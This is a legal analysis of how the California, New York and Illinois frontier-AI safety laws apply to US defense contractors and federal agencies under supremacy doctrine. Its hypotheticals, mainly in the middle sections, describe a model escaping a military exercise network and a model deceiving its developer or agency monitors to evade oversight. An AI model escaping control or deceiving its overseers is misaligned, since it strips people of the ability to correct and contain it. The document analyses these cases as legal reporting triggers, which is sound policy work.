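# Federal supremacy limits on applying US state frontier-AI laws to defense work

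## The two state laws and the federal supremacy rules

California and New York have each passed a law imposing safety and disclosure duties on the companies that train the largest AI models. Some of those companies also work for the US military. The US Constitution limits what a state may demand of the federal government and, much less strictly, of the private firms the government hires. Whether a state duty applies to a particular piece of defense work therefore depends partly on the wording of the state law and partly on federal doctrine that courts developed over two centuries in disputes about banks, taxes and army suppliers.

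Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it has been in force since 1 January 2026. *Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025) describes it as the first US state law aimed specifically at advanced AI systems and traces its design to the failure of SB 1047, a bill by the same state senator that Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required outside audits and shutdown mechanisms, whereas SB 53 mostly requires disclosure.

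New York's law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025, then signed an amendment on 27 March 2026 that repealed and replaced it. The new text takes effect on 1 January 2027. It adopts California's size thresholds and much of California's language, as the law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Accounts of the RAISE Act from before the amendment describe the repealed version.

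### Who owes the duties

The enacted California text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and the amended New York text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, share their main definitions almost word for word. A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data that produces general-purpose output and can do a wide range of tasks. It is a frontier model if its training, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, took more than 10^26 computing operations. Anyone who has trained or begun training a frontier model is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers.

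Both laws are about catastrophic risk, which has a fairly exact meaning. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft in a human, with no meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user. (Both definitions leave out risk from lawful activity of the federal government, which matters a good deal for defense work.)

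Both laws define "critical safety incident" narrowly. Theft of a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, and so does loss of control of a model. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass also counts. An incident without actual harm counts only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. So if a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of a model in military use and nobody got hurt, neither law would require a report of the theft.

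### The duties side by side

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier AI framework (large developers) | Write it, publish it and follow it; review it yearly; publish material changes within 30 days | Same, with a description "in detail" |
| Transparency report (all frontier developers; more content from large ones) | Before or when deploying a new or substantially modified model | Same |
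| Summaries of risk assessments for internal use (large developers) | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the state office agrees to |
| Report of a critical safety incident (all frontier developers) | Within 15 days of discovering it | Within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so |
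| Incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury (all frontier developers) | Within 24 hours, to a suitable authority | Same |
| Misleading statements | No materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or, for large developers, about following the framework | Same |
| Who receives the summaries and incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
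| Who enforces | Attorney General | Attorney General; the new office for missing or false disclosure statements |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

Both laws center on the framework, which must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the safeguards that apply at those thresholds, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of the developer's internal use of its models. Neither law sets the thresholds, but in both states a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework is liable for a penalty. A developer that writes a stricter framework therefore takes on a stricter legal duty, which may discourage strict frameworks.

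Every frontier developer's transparency report has to list basic facts such as the model's release date, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A developer can put all this in the system card or model card it publishes with a new model.

The two states' incident-reporting rules differ sharply, and a company subject to both will in practice follow New York's 72-hour deadline. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* points out that telling the police within 24 hours does not replace the report to the New York office. Either state may by regulation accept a federal reporting regime as a substitute if it is at least substantially equivalent, but New York would still require a copy of each report.

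The penalty clauses apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law in both states but faces no civil penalty under these clauses. For a company that barely qualifies as large, a $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

Each state also has provisions the other lacks. New York forbids a large frontier developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it files a disclosure statement about its ownership and contacts and pays a share of the new office's costs. A developer that doesn't file the statement can be penalized $1,000 a day. California protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report dangers or violations, and lets them sue to enforce that protection. New York's RAISE Act creates no private right to sue over violations, and it covers only frontier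 models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

### The Supremacy Clause and *McCulloch*

The Supremacy Clause, in Article VI of the Constitution, makes the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds the judges of every state to them.

The founding case on state interference with federal business is *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819). Congress had chartered the Bank of the United States. Maryland taxed the notes issued by the bank's branch in the state, and a suit on the state's behalf sought penalties from McCulloch, the branch's cashier. Chief Justice John Marshall reasoned that if federal law is supreme, no state can have the power to "retard, impede, burden, or in any manner control" the operation of the laws that Congress makes to carry out federal powers. The U.S. Supreme Court held the tax void, but it said Maryland could still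 tax the bank's real estate in common with other real estate in the state. The case thus already contained the idea that a state may sometimes apply its ordinary rules to federal business on ordinary terms.

GPO's *Prior Debts, National Supremacy, and Oaths of Office* (2017), the Article VI chapter of the official annotated Constitution, recounts that Marshall soon went further, in 1824 treating private contractors, too, as immune from state taxes on their dealings with the government. But in 1937 the Court, by five votes to four, let a state tax a federal contractor's gross receipts, and later cases limited tax immunity to the government itself and bodies so closely tied to it that the two are not really separate. In 2017, GPO still found the law on state regulation of contractors less settled. The U.S. Supreme Court has since said in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) that, unless a statute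 provides otherwise, a state may tax and regulate a federal contractor so long as it treats other private firms the same way.

### Preemption, immunity and contractor defenses

*Within Bounds* (Rubenstein 2026), an article on state power over federal contractors, divides the modern law into three limits. The limits partly overlap, but each requires a different kind of proof.

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer for Congress, sets out its forms. Express preemption applies when a federal statute or regulation explicitly rules out state law. Field preemption applies when federal regulation is so thorough, or the federal interest so dominant, that states cannot add even rules that agree with the federal ones. Conflict preemption applies when a company cannot obey both sets of rules, or when the state rule obstructs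 what Congress set out to do. In 1941, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a Pennsylvania law that made noncitizens register with the state, because Congress already had a complete registration scheme.

When deciding whether federal law preempts state law, courts sometimes presume that Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional powers over health and safety. In a 2000 case about oil tankers, the U.S. Supreme Court dropped that presumption for areas with a long history of federal regulation, and national defense is an obvious candidate. Adkins and colleagues add that the Court seemed to retreat from this reasoning in 2009, so it would be unwise to rely on it heavily. Any federal rule that displaces state law must also come from the Constitution or from a valid statute or treaty, as the Court repeated in *Hencely*, so an agency's general preference for less state regulation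 is not enough.

Intergovernmental immunity comes from *McCulloch*. It now bars state laws that regulate the United States directly or discriminate against the federal government or its contractors, even if those laws don't conflict with a federal statute. In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a state law that made workers' compensation easier to win only for people doing federal work at Hanford, a former nuclear weapons site. The law violated the immunity because it put costs on the federal government that state and private employers did not bear. Congress can waive the immunity, but only in clear terms.

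Contractor defenses protect a private company from state-law liability for doing what the government told it to do. The standard example is *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), in which the father of a drowned Marine pilot argued that a helicopter's escape hatch should have opened inward, although the government's contract required it to open outward. Treating these defenses separately from preemption is more useful in practice, even though the Court in *Boyle* reasoned in terms of preemption, because the evidence for them is a contract specification or an order rather than an act of Congress. Extending the defense to the state AI laws takes some argument, because *Boyle* was a suit for damages over an injury, whereas those laws impose publishing and reporting duties that a state attorney general enforces.

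### Four kinds of defense work

Both laws apply based on who trained a model and whether someone has "deployed" it, regardless of who the customer is. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Handing a model over mainly so that the recipient can help develop or evaluate it does not count. It therefore makes sense to sort defense work by who built the model and who changed it.

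The first case is a commercial model that the developer sells to the military unchanged. The framework covers the model because the developer trained it, and the sale counts as an ordinary deployment. The sale usually does not require a new transparency report, because that duty applies to new or substantially modified models and the developer will have published a report when it first released the model. If the military gets the model before anyone else, the report is due then.

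A version that the developer adapts for classified use is a harder case. It is still a frontier model, because fine-tuning adds to the compute total. Whether it requires a new report depends partly on whether the changes are substantial enough. The developer has some say in this, because its own framework must explain how it decides when a modification is that large. The answer also depends on whether the developer has deployed the adapted version. It may not have done so while an agency is only testing the version, but the developer can no longer argue this once people use it for real work.

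Sometimes another contractor adapts the model, as when a defense firm licenses one and fine-tunes it on military data. Suppose the original training took 3 × 10^26 operations and the defense firm adds 10^24, about a third of one percent of that. Both statutes define a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", which suggests that the defense firm is not one. A state could argue that the total for a frontier model includes the original training run, and that whoever fine-tunes the model inherits that total. The first reading seems to fit the words better, but the text does not settle the question. Either way, the original developer keeps its own duties, since it deployed the model when it handed it to the defense firm. But the California deadline runs from the day the developer discovers an incident, and a developer with no access to a classified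 network may never discover one that happens there.

The last kind is a model that a federal agency or government laboratory trains for itself. There may be no private developer, and the first issue is whether an agency is a "person" under the statute. If a company runs the laboratory for the government, another issue is whether the company or the government legally did the training.

### The order of the tests

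The first question in a particular case is whether the state law's text places the duty at issue on this company for this model. SB 53, by its own terms, does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal entity and a frontier developer, so the second question is whether such a conflict exists. The remaining questions concern federal limits: whether the state is regulating the federal government itself; if it is regulating a private contractor, whether it treats that contractor like any other company; whether secrecy rules forbid the disclosure; whether the government ordered the conduct the state objects to; and whether Congress or the President has overridden state AI laws more generally.

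The analysis starts with the state statute because federal law has nothing to displace if the statute does not impose the duty. Courts also prefer not to decide a constitutional question when an ordinary reading of a statute resolves the case. Several of the federal tests are also comparisons that depend on exactly what the state requires. In *Hencely*, the U.S. Supreme Court observed that federal law generally does not displace state law when a contractor could comply with both its contract and the state's rule. Both state laws, for example, let a developer redact what it publishes where national security requires it, so a duty that looks incompatible with secret work may only require publishing a redacted document.

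The comparison also has to be made separately for each duty. SB 53 yields only "to the extent" that it conflicts with a federal contract or is preempted by federal law, so a contract term that prevents a developer from publishing a transparency report does not remove the developer's duty to report a critical safety incident.

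## What the statutes themselves exclude

Neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act contains a general exemption for defense work. The RAISE Act's exceptions cover university research and a state computing consortium, but not military contractors. A defense project can still fall wholly or partly outside the two laws because of how they define a few ordinary words.

### Federal agencies and the word "person"

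Under New York's amended RAISE Act, only a "person" can be a frontier developer. The version published by the New York State Senate defines "person" with a list of business forms ending with "any other nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert". The word "other" implies that everything earlier in the list is nongovernmental too. So a federal agency that trains its own frontier model is not a frontier developer under the Act and has none of a frontier developer's duties. A company that trains a model under contract for an agency is still a "person" under the Act.

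The definition also affects the revenue test. An affiliate must itself be a "person", so if the federal government took a controlling stake in a small AI company, federal revenue would not count toward the $500 million that makes a developer large.

SB 53 uses the word "person" without defining it. California courts presume that general words in a statute do not cover government bodies if covering them would infringe on sovereign powers, unless the legislature expressly provides otherwise. The California Supreme Court applied this presumption in *Wells v. One2One Learning Foundation* (2006). It held that a whistleblower could not sue public school districts as "persons" under the state's False Claims Act, but could sue the operators of charter schools, even though charter schools are part of the public school system. *Wells* concerned California's own public bodies, but the argument for excluding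 a federal agency is at least as strong. The holding on charter school operators suggests that a private body doing public work, such as a contractor, does not inherit the government's exemption.

The rest of SB 53 also suggests that a federal entity cannot be a frontier developer. In the enacted text, which AGORA reproduces, the clause on federal contracts refers to a contract "between a federal government entity and a frontier developer", which would be an odd phrase if a federal entity could be a frontier developer. The one opposing argument comes from SB 1047, which was vetoed in 2024. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the final text of that bill, had the same definition of "person" that New York now has, including the word "nongovernmental". SB 53 lacks this definition, and a litigant could call the omission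 deliberate, but that seems a weak basis for regulating the Pentagon.

### Risk from lawful federal activity

Both laws exclude from catastrophic risk any foreseeable and material risk from "lawful activity of the federal government". Neither defines the phrase, which has at least two possible meanings.

On a narrow reading, the exclusion covers harm that the government lawfully inflicts. Suppose a military command uses a frontier model to attack an enemy's power grid, lets it run without human supervision, and does $2 billion in damage. This is a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, and the damage exceeds the $1 billion threshold. Without the exclusion, the developer would have to treat the risk of such an attack as catastrophic and explain publicly how it manages that risk. Nuclear weapons design raises the same problem, because the statutory list of dangers includes expert-level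 help in creating a nuclear weapon, and federal laboratories design these weapons lawfully.

On a broad reading, the exclusion covers any risk that arises in the course of lawful federal work, including accidents. If an agency lawfully hires a developer and the project goes wrong, the risk came "from" the project.

The narrow reading fits the text better. A contractor's training run is the contractor's activity, and a malfunction is hardly anyone's activity. The two neighboring exclusions also support the narrow reading. One covers risk arising from information that is publicly available elsewhere, and the other covers harm to which the model did not materially contribute. In both cases, the model is not the real source of the danger. Harm the government chooses to inflict fits that pattern, but an accident the model causes does not. SB 53 also requires courts to construe it liberally to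 achieve its purposes, which weighs against broad exceptions.

The bill's history is the best evidence for the broad reading. SB 1047 had no such exclusion from its equivalent term, "critical harm". It dealt with federal work through a contract clause and added that the duties still applied to any use outside a federal contract, even if a federal body had already developed, trained or used the model. SB 53 dropped that addition and gained the exclusion late. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists "lawful activity of the federal government" among several exemptions added since the committee's earlier vote "to address opposition concerns". The committee's earlier analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), was for a 16 July hearing, so the exclusion probably entered the bill between then and the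 amendments of 5 September.

There is little sign that anyone was trying to exempt defense projects as such. The September analysis does not explain which federal activities the exemption was for, and it groups the exemption with the one for publicly available information. The industry letter quoted in the analysis raises national security mainly as a worry about adversaries obtaining what developers disclose. This weakens the argument that the exemption might deserve a generous reading because it was added to satisfy opponents.

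The word "lawful" causes a separate difficulty. Few state attorneys general would want to argue that the exclusion does not apply because a federal operation was illegal, since they would have to prove the illegality in court, perhaps without access to the facts.

Even the broad reading would not exempt a defense project completely. The exclusion is part of the definition of catastrophic risk, so it affects only duties that depend on that term.

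| Provision | Does it depend on "catastrophic risk"? |
| --- | --- |
| Frontier AI framework | Yes |
| Transparency report: release date, intended uses and other basic facts | No |
| Transparency report: summaries of risk assessments | Yes |
| Summaries of risk assessments for internal use | Yes |
| Incident report: theft of or tampering with weights that results in death or injury | No |
| Incident report: loss of control that causes death or injury | No |
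| Incident report: harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass | Yes |
| Incident report: a model that deceives its developer | Yes, because the deception must show materially increased catastrophic risk |

### A model that escapes during a defense project

Suppose a developer adapts a model for a military cyber unit. During an authorized exercise, the model escapes the exercise network and starts running on civilian computers without being ordered to.

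On the narrow reading, the exclusion does not apply, because the government did not carry out the escape. Both laws list a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" as one of the dangers, and here the military is the user. If an escape that could kill more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage was foreseeable, the developer should have covered it in its framework. On the broad reading, the developer could leave the risk out because it came from a lawful exercise.

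The two readings differ less over whether the developer must report the escape. On either reading, the developer must report it if the model disables a hospital's computers and a patient dies, because a loss of control that causes death is a critical safety incident in its own right. The developer doesn't have to report it on either reading if the escape does no harm and involves no deception. The choice of reading matters if the model does, say, $1.5 billion in damage without hurting anyone, which is harm from a catastrophic risk only on the narrow reading.

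It could also matter if the model deceived its developer to escape. A developer relying on the broad reading would argue that the deception increased only the risks of federal work. That argument would be hard to maintain if the developer sold a closely related version to ordinary customers, since a tendency to deceive in a military exercise is also evidence about the commercial version.

Both readings leave a gap because deception counts only if the model uses it "against the frontier developer". On a classified network, the agency may run the monitoring, and a model that deceives the agency's staff has not necessarily deceived the developer.

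California's employee protections define catastrophic risk separately, but with the same federal exclusion. Under the broad reading of that exclusion, an engineer who warned the state attorney general that a lawful defense project could kill thousands of people would lose the protection for reports of catastrophic danger. The engineer would have to rely on the separate protection for reporting violations of SB 53, or on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in force.

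### When delivery to the military counts as deployment

Deploying a model triggers the duty to publish a transparency report. Delivering the model to a single military unit counts as deployment, because the unit is a third party that receives it for use. This is true even if there is no sale or public release, and even if the model runs on a network that nobody outside the government can see.

Several of SB 1047's duties applied before a developer used a model for anything beyond training and evaluation, or made it available for "commercial or public, or foreseeably public, use". A developer could at least have argued that a secret delivery to the military was neither commercial nor public, an argument the current wording rules out.

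Neither law defines "third party", but the natural meaning is anyone other than the developer, which includes an agency that commissions a model. A developer might argue that the agency is not a third party because it is a party to the contract. But every paying customer has a contract with the developer, so on this argument selling a model would never count as deploying it, and the duty to publish would nearly disappear.

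The exception for access whose "primary purpose" is development or evaluation is more useful to defense projects. A developer that gives such access has not deployed the model. Government testers who check whether a model can write malware are clearly evaluating it. An agency that tries unfinished versions on its own data and sends back corrections is helping to develop it.

Pilot programs are harder to classify. If 500 intelligence analysts use a model on live material for six months and then fill in a survey, the program mostly evaluates whether the tool suits their work, even though the agency may call it an evaluation of the model, which is what the exception covers. The analysts are also doing real work with the model, so it is doubtful that evaluation is the primary purpose. The statutes set no time limit on testing, so much would depend on the facts, and the contract's name for the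 program would probably not settle the matter. A cautious developer would have its report ready by the first operational use.

Even if the exception applies, it removes only the transparency report requirement. A large developer's framework must cover its frontier models whether or not the developer has deployed them, and developers must report incidents involving any of their frontier models. A model that spends a year in military testing is therefore already subject to most of the law.

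### Contractors that fine-tune another company's model

Whether a defense firm that fine-tunes another company's model becomes a frontier developer depends on whether the original training run counts toward the firm's own total. The two possible readings give different answers in the first and third of these cases:

| Original training | Contractor's fine-tuning | Is the contractor a frontier developer if only its own computing counts? | Is it one if the total counts? |
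| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 × 10^26 | 10^24 | No | Yes |
| 3 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| 8 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | No | Yes |

The third case is the best argument for counting total computing. The original model was below the threshold, so the company did not become a frontier developer by training it. The fine-tuned version is above the threshold, at 1.1 × 10^26. If only the contractor's own computing counts, that version is a frontier model with no frontier developer, so nobody owes the duties. A California court that took the liberal-construction clause seriously might want to avoid this result.

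Still, counting only the contractor's own computing seems the better reading. The statute refers to what "the person" has used. The rule that adds the stages together still has a purpose on this reading, because it stops a company from avoiding the threshold by splitting its own training into a base run and a long period of reinforcement learning. The Assembly committee's staff also seem to have understood the definition this way. The September analysis describes a frontier developer as someone "who has access to the level of compute required to meet that threshold". That differs slightly from what the statute says, but it would be a strange description of a firm doing a small fine-tuning job.

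Counting the total would also have consequences that are hard to accept. The biggest defense contractors have revenues far above $500 million, so each would become a large frontier developer after a few hours of fine-tuning a licensed model, and would have to publish a framework and file risk summaries. The committee, however, described SB 53 as "very light-touch" and aimed at developers of the most powerful and expensive models.

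SB 1047 had dealt with the problem directly. A company that fine-tuned a covered model became a developer in its own right if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The defense firm in the first row used a thirtieth as many operations. SB 53 has no separate threshold for fine-tuning. Its drafters may not have thought the matter through, because the definition of "frontier developer" came late. The successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that an earlier draft regulated "large developers" and later versions changed the term to "frontier developer". The committee noted that the amendments had gone into print only late in the week before its hearing.

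Before the bill passed, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet asked, in a letter quoted in the September analysis, for a statement that a developer's obligations do not extend to models that unaffiliated parties have substantially modified. The enacted law has no such statement. It requires the original developer to report critical safety incidents "pertaining to" its frontier models, and the developer cannot safely assume that a version fine-tuned by a defense firm is no longer one of them.

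New York's RAISE Act gives the original developer a slightly stronger defense, because it may argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible for a harm. A federal agency is not a person under the Act, but it is surely an entity, so a developer could blame the military's changes to a model or the way the military used it. This defense will rarely defeat a penalty, though, because the Act penalizes developers for failing to publish, report, tell the truth or follow the framework, not for causing the harm.

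### Models developed or used in other states

The RAISE Act applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". A model that meets this test is covered wherever an incident occurs. If a developer sells a model to customers in Manhattan and the same model causes a fatal accident at a military base in Nevada, the developer has to report the accident to New York.

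A model trained from scratch in Texas for the military and run only on servers in Virginia would be outside the act. It is less clear whether the act covers a military adaptation of a commercial model. The duty to publish transparency reports covers a "substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", which suggests that an adaptation is a version of the old model and not a new one. If so, the commercial model's presence in New York brings the military version within the act too.

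New York's law might cover even a purely military model that has only a small connection to the state. If a few engineers worked on the model in New York City, its developer would have built it partly in the state. Use by soldiers at Fort Drum or West Point might also be enough, although state law does not apply in the ordinary way on every military base.

SB 53 has no territorial clause, but California courts presume that the legislature did not intend a statute to govern conduct outside the state. The California Supreme Court applied this rule in *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), a dispute about overtime pay. The presumption is little help to a developer headquartered in San Francisco, because SB 53 regulates writing a framework, publishing documents and sending reports, which such a company does in California wherever the military uses its model. It would help a company based elsewhere that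 trained and delivered a military model without any contact with California. If the company sold the model to the general public, its customers in California would probably be enough of a connection for SB 53 to apply. In practice, SB 53 may not differ much in reach from New York's law, which states its territorial limit explicitly.

Neither state's current definition of catastrophic risk depends on where the harm happens, so an accident at an overseas base can count just as one in Los Angeles can. SB 1047 was narrower for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, which it covered only where the loss of that infrastructure would have a debilitating effect in California.

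### Illinois

On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the third state to require transparency from frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties begin a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' laws as substantially harmonized and as a de facto national standard.

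The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from catastrophic risk, in the same words and the same place as the other two laws. It also limits "person" to nongovernmental bodies, as New York does. A court interpreting the exclusion in one of these states will therefore probably look at court decisions in the other two.

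The main provisions of the Illinois law have no counterpart to SB 53's clauses on federal contracts and preemption. Without a contract clause, a developer whose federal contract conflicts with the Illinois law has to rely on federal law for its legal defense. The lack of a preemption clause changes nothing, since federal law prevails under the Supremacy Clause whether or not a state acknowledges it.

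Illinois's exception from deployment also covers access for "researching" a model, which would help a military laboratory that wants to study a model without using it in operations. Its wording on fine-tuning is a little worse for contractors. It defines a frontier developer as a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", and omits the phrase about what the person has used. This makes it easier to argue that the original training run counts against whoever fine-tunes the model.

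The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February 2026, proposed to shield developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided that they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer could meet the publication conditions by entering into a qualifying agreement with a federal agency. None of the three enacted laws gives developers that kind of credit for an agreement with the federal government.

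## When the terms of a defense contract displace the California law

A contract does not normally excuse anyone from obeying a statute, but section 5(d) of the State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) makes an exception for contracts between a federal entity and a frontier developer. The act yields to such a contract only "to the extent that it strictly conflicts" with the contract's terms. The next subsection separately exempts anything that federal law preempts, so section 5(d) must cover more than preemption. It lets a contract term prevail over the state law even if no act of Congress backs the term, and even if the developer could not prove a contractor defense.

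New York's RAISE Act has no such clause, which will make California's less useful to developers from 1 January 2027. If a contract term displaces California's duty to post a transparency report for a model that both laws cover, the developer will still have to post essentially the same report under New York law, unless it can redact the sensitive parts or find a defense in federal law.

### "To the extent" and "strictly"

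Because of the words "to the extent", a developer is excused only from the conflicting duty, and sometimes from only part of it. For example, a transparency report has to list the languages a model supports. If a contract forbids a developer to reveal which languages a military model supports, the developer can leave out that item but must publish the rest of the report.

The same limit applies to the employee protections in SB 53. They forbid developers from making contracts that prevent employees responsible for critical safety risks from reporting serious dangers to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. If a federal contract bars those employees from telling anyone outside the company and the federal government, SB 53 no longer protects reports to the state attorney general, but it still protects reports to a federal authority or a manager. Section 5(d) does not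 affect California's older whistleblower law, because that law is not part of SB 53.

The word "strictly" is harder to interpret. It could mean that the developer cannot obey both the contract and the act, or only that the act makes the contract more difficult to perform. Suppose a contract requires delivery of a new model on 1 March and the developer won't finish its transparency report until April. SB 53 requires the report no later than deployment, so it obstructs timely delivery. But the developer could have obeyed both by starting the report earlier.

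The impossibility reading seems better, because "strictly" would add very little to "conflicts" if any inconvenience were enough. The act's liberal-construction clause also weighs against a broad exception. In addition, the act describes its duties as cumulative with those under other law, which suggests that the legislature expected developers to meet both wherever they could.

Under this reading, a developer whose contract forbids publication without the agency's approval may still be able to comply with both the contract and the California law until it has asked for approval and the agency has refused. If the developer never asks, its failure to publish is a choice rather than something the contract required.

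### Which terms and whose contract

A defense contract displaces the California law only where the law conflicts with a term of the contract. A Pentagon strategy memo, a demand made in negotiations and a program manager's phone call are not terms unless the parties write their contents into the agreement. A security manual that the contract incorporates by reference probably counts as a term. It is less clear what happens if a contract refers to "department policy" and the department changes that policy after signing.

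The contract must also be between a federal entity and a frontier developer, which excludes many of the arrangements through which the military gets AI. For example, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) states that the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, Anthropic's set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners since March 2025. In July 2025, Anthropic also received a direct two-year agreement with the Pentagon's AI office, worth up to $200 million. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) reports that the contractor Palantir runs Claude on classified networks as part of its Maven Smart System.

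A secrecy term in a developer's direct agreement with the Pentagon can displace SB 53. The same term can't displace it if Palantir passes the term on from its federal contract to Anthropic in a private license, because the license is not a contract with a federal entity. The law's wording is clear on this, though a developer could argue that its legal position then depends on paperwork, since the Pentagon's need for secrecy is the same in both cases. The developer can avoid the problem by signing a short nondisclosure agreement directly with the agency.

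Selling through a subsidiary could cause the same problem. SB 53 includes affiliates' revenue in a developer's total, but section 5(d) does not mention affiliates. A subsidiary that sells to the government and has never trained a model is probably not a frontier developer, so its contract would not displace the law for the parent company.

### Other transaction agreements

The July 2025 award to Anthropic was an "other transaction" agreement, a flexible arrangement that the Pentagon uses for research and prototypes. Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, writes that much of the reporting suggests the Pentagon's other recent AI deals take this form too. These agreements are not covered by the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main rulebook for purchasing, or by the statute that governs disputes over ordinary federal contracts. The parties have to negotiate nearly all the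 terms themselves, including how to settle disagreements and who may terminate.

Whether other transaction agreements are "contracts" under section 5(d) is open to argument. The federal statute that authorizes them distinguishes them from contracts, grants and cooperative agreements, so a state attorney general could argue that the California legislature chose one of several familiar legal categories and left out the others. The liberal-construction clause would support reading the exception this narrowly.

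A binding other transaction agreement should probably count as a contract under SB 53. Federal law distinguishes these agreements from contracts to free them from procurement rules, which SB 53 does not concern. California's Civil Code defines a contract simply as an agreement to do or not to do a certain thing. A developer whose binding promises to the Pentagon conflict with state law also faces the same problem whatever the document is called. A nonbinding memorandum of understanding would not count, because a developer can obey state law without breaching it.

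### A ban on disclosing that the model exists

Suppose a direct contract forbids the developer to reveal a military model's existence to anyone outside the federal government.

| Duty under SB 53 | Does it survive the ban? |
| --- | --- |
| Publish a framework | Yes, since the framework does not have to name individual models |
| Apply the framework to the secret model | Yes |
| Publish a transparency report | No, since even a heavily redacted report would reveal a new model |
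| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use | Yes, if the developer can write them without revealing the model |
| Report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days | Depends on the facts |
| Report an imminent danger to life within 24 hours | Yes, if a federal authority is a suitable recipient |
| Make no misleading statements | Yes |

The 24-hour report may go to any authority appropriate to the incident, including a law enforcement agency with jurisdiction. The wording does not exclude federal agencies, so the developer can often make this report without breaching the ban.

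The 15-day report has to go to California's Office of Emergency Services. The office's reporting form must ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use. The act does not require the form to ask for the model's name. A developer with several public models might therefore describe the incident in general terms without revealing that a secret one exists. If that is impossible, the duty yields. A narrower ban, on public disclosure only, would leave the duty in place, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law. (If the information is classified, federal secrecy rules apply whatever the contract provides.)

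The ban allows the developer to stay silent about the military model but not to lie about it. For example, the developer can't publish a list of "all our frontier models" that omits the military model, because the contract doesn't require it to publish such a list.

### A right to use the model for any lawful purpose

In an AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Tillipman notes that he set a 180-day deadline, which fell in early July. Hegseth also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and she reads this as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms.

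As of March 2026, no comparable clause was yet standard across the government. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, had drafted one that would bar an AI system from refusing requests because of the vendor's "discretionary policies".

SB 53 does not restrict what anyone may use a model for, so a contractual right to any lawful use does not conflict with the law's duties to publish and report, though it could conflict with a developer's duty to follow its own framework.

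Suppose a developer promises in its framework that every model above a certain capability level will run with a filter that blocks help with making pathogens. An Army laboratory wants the model for lawful biodefense research, and its contract requires a version that refuses no lawful request. The developer would breach the contract by keeping the filter, but removing it would break the framework and risk a penalty. Section 5(d) would appear to excuse the developer from its promise about the filter for that version only, and the developer would still be bound by its promises about protecting the model's weights.

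The conflict is less certain if the contract merely grants a right to any lawful use. Such a term might only bar the vendor from objecting to a use, without requiring the model to perform every task. According to Tillipman, OpenAI describes its 2026 agreement with the Pentagon as permitting any lawful use but letting the company run its own safeguards in the cloud, with cleared staff involved. She finds that the published terms do not specify which provision controls if the safeguards block a lawful use.

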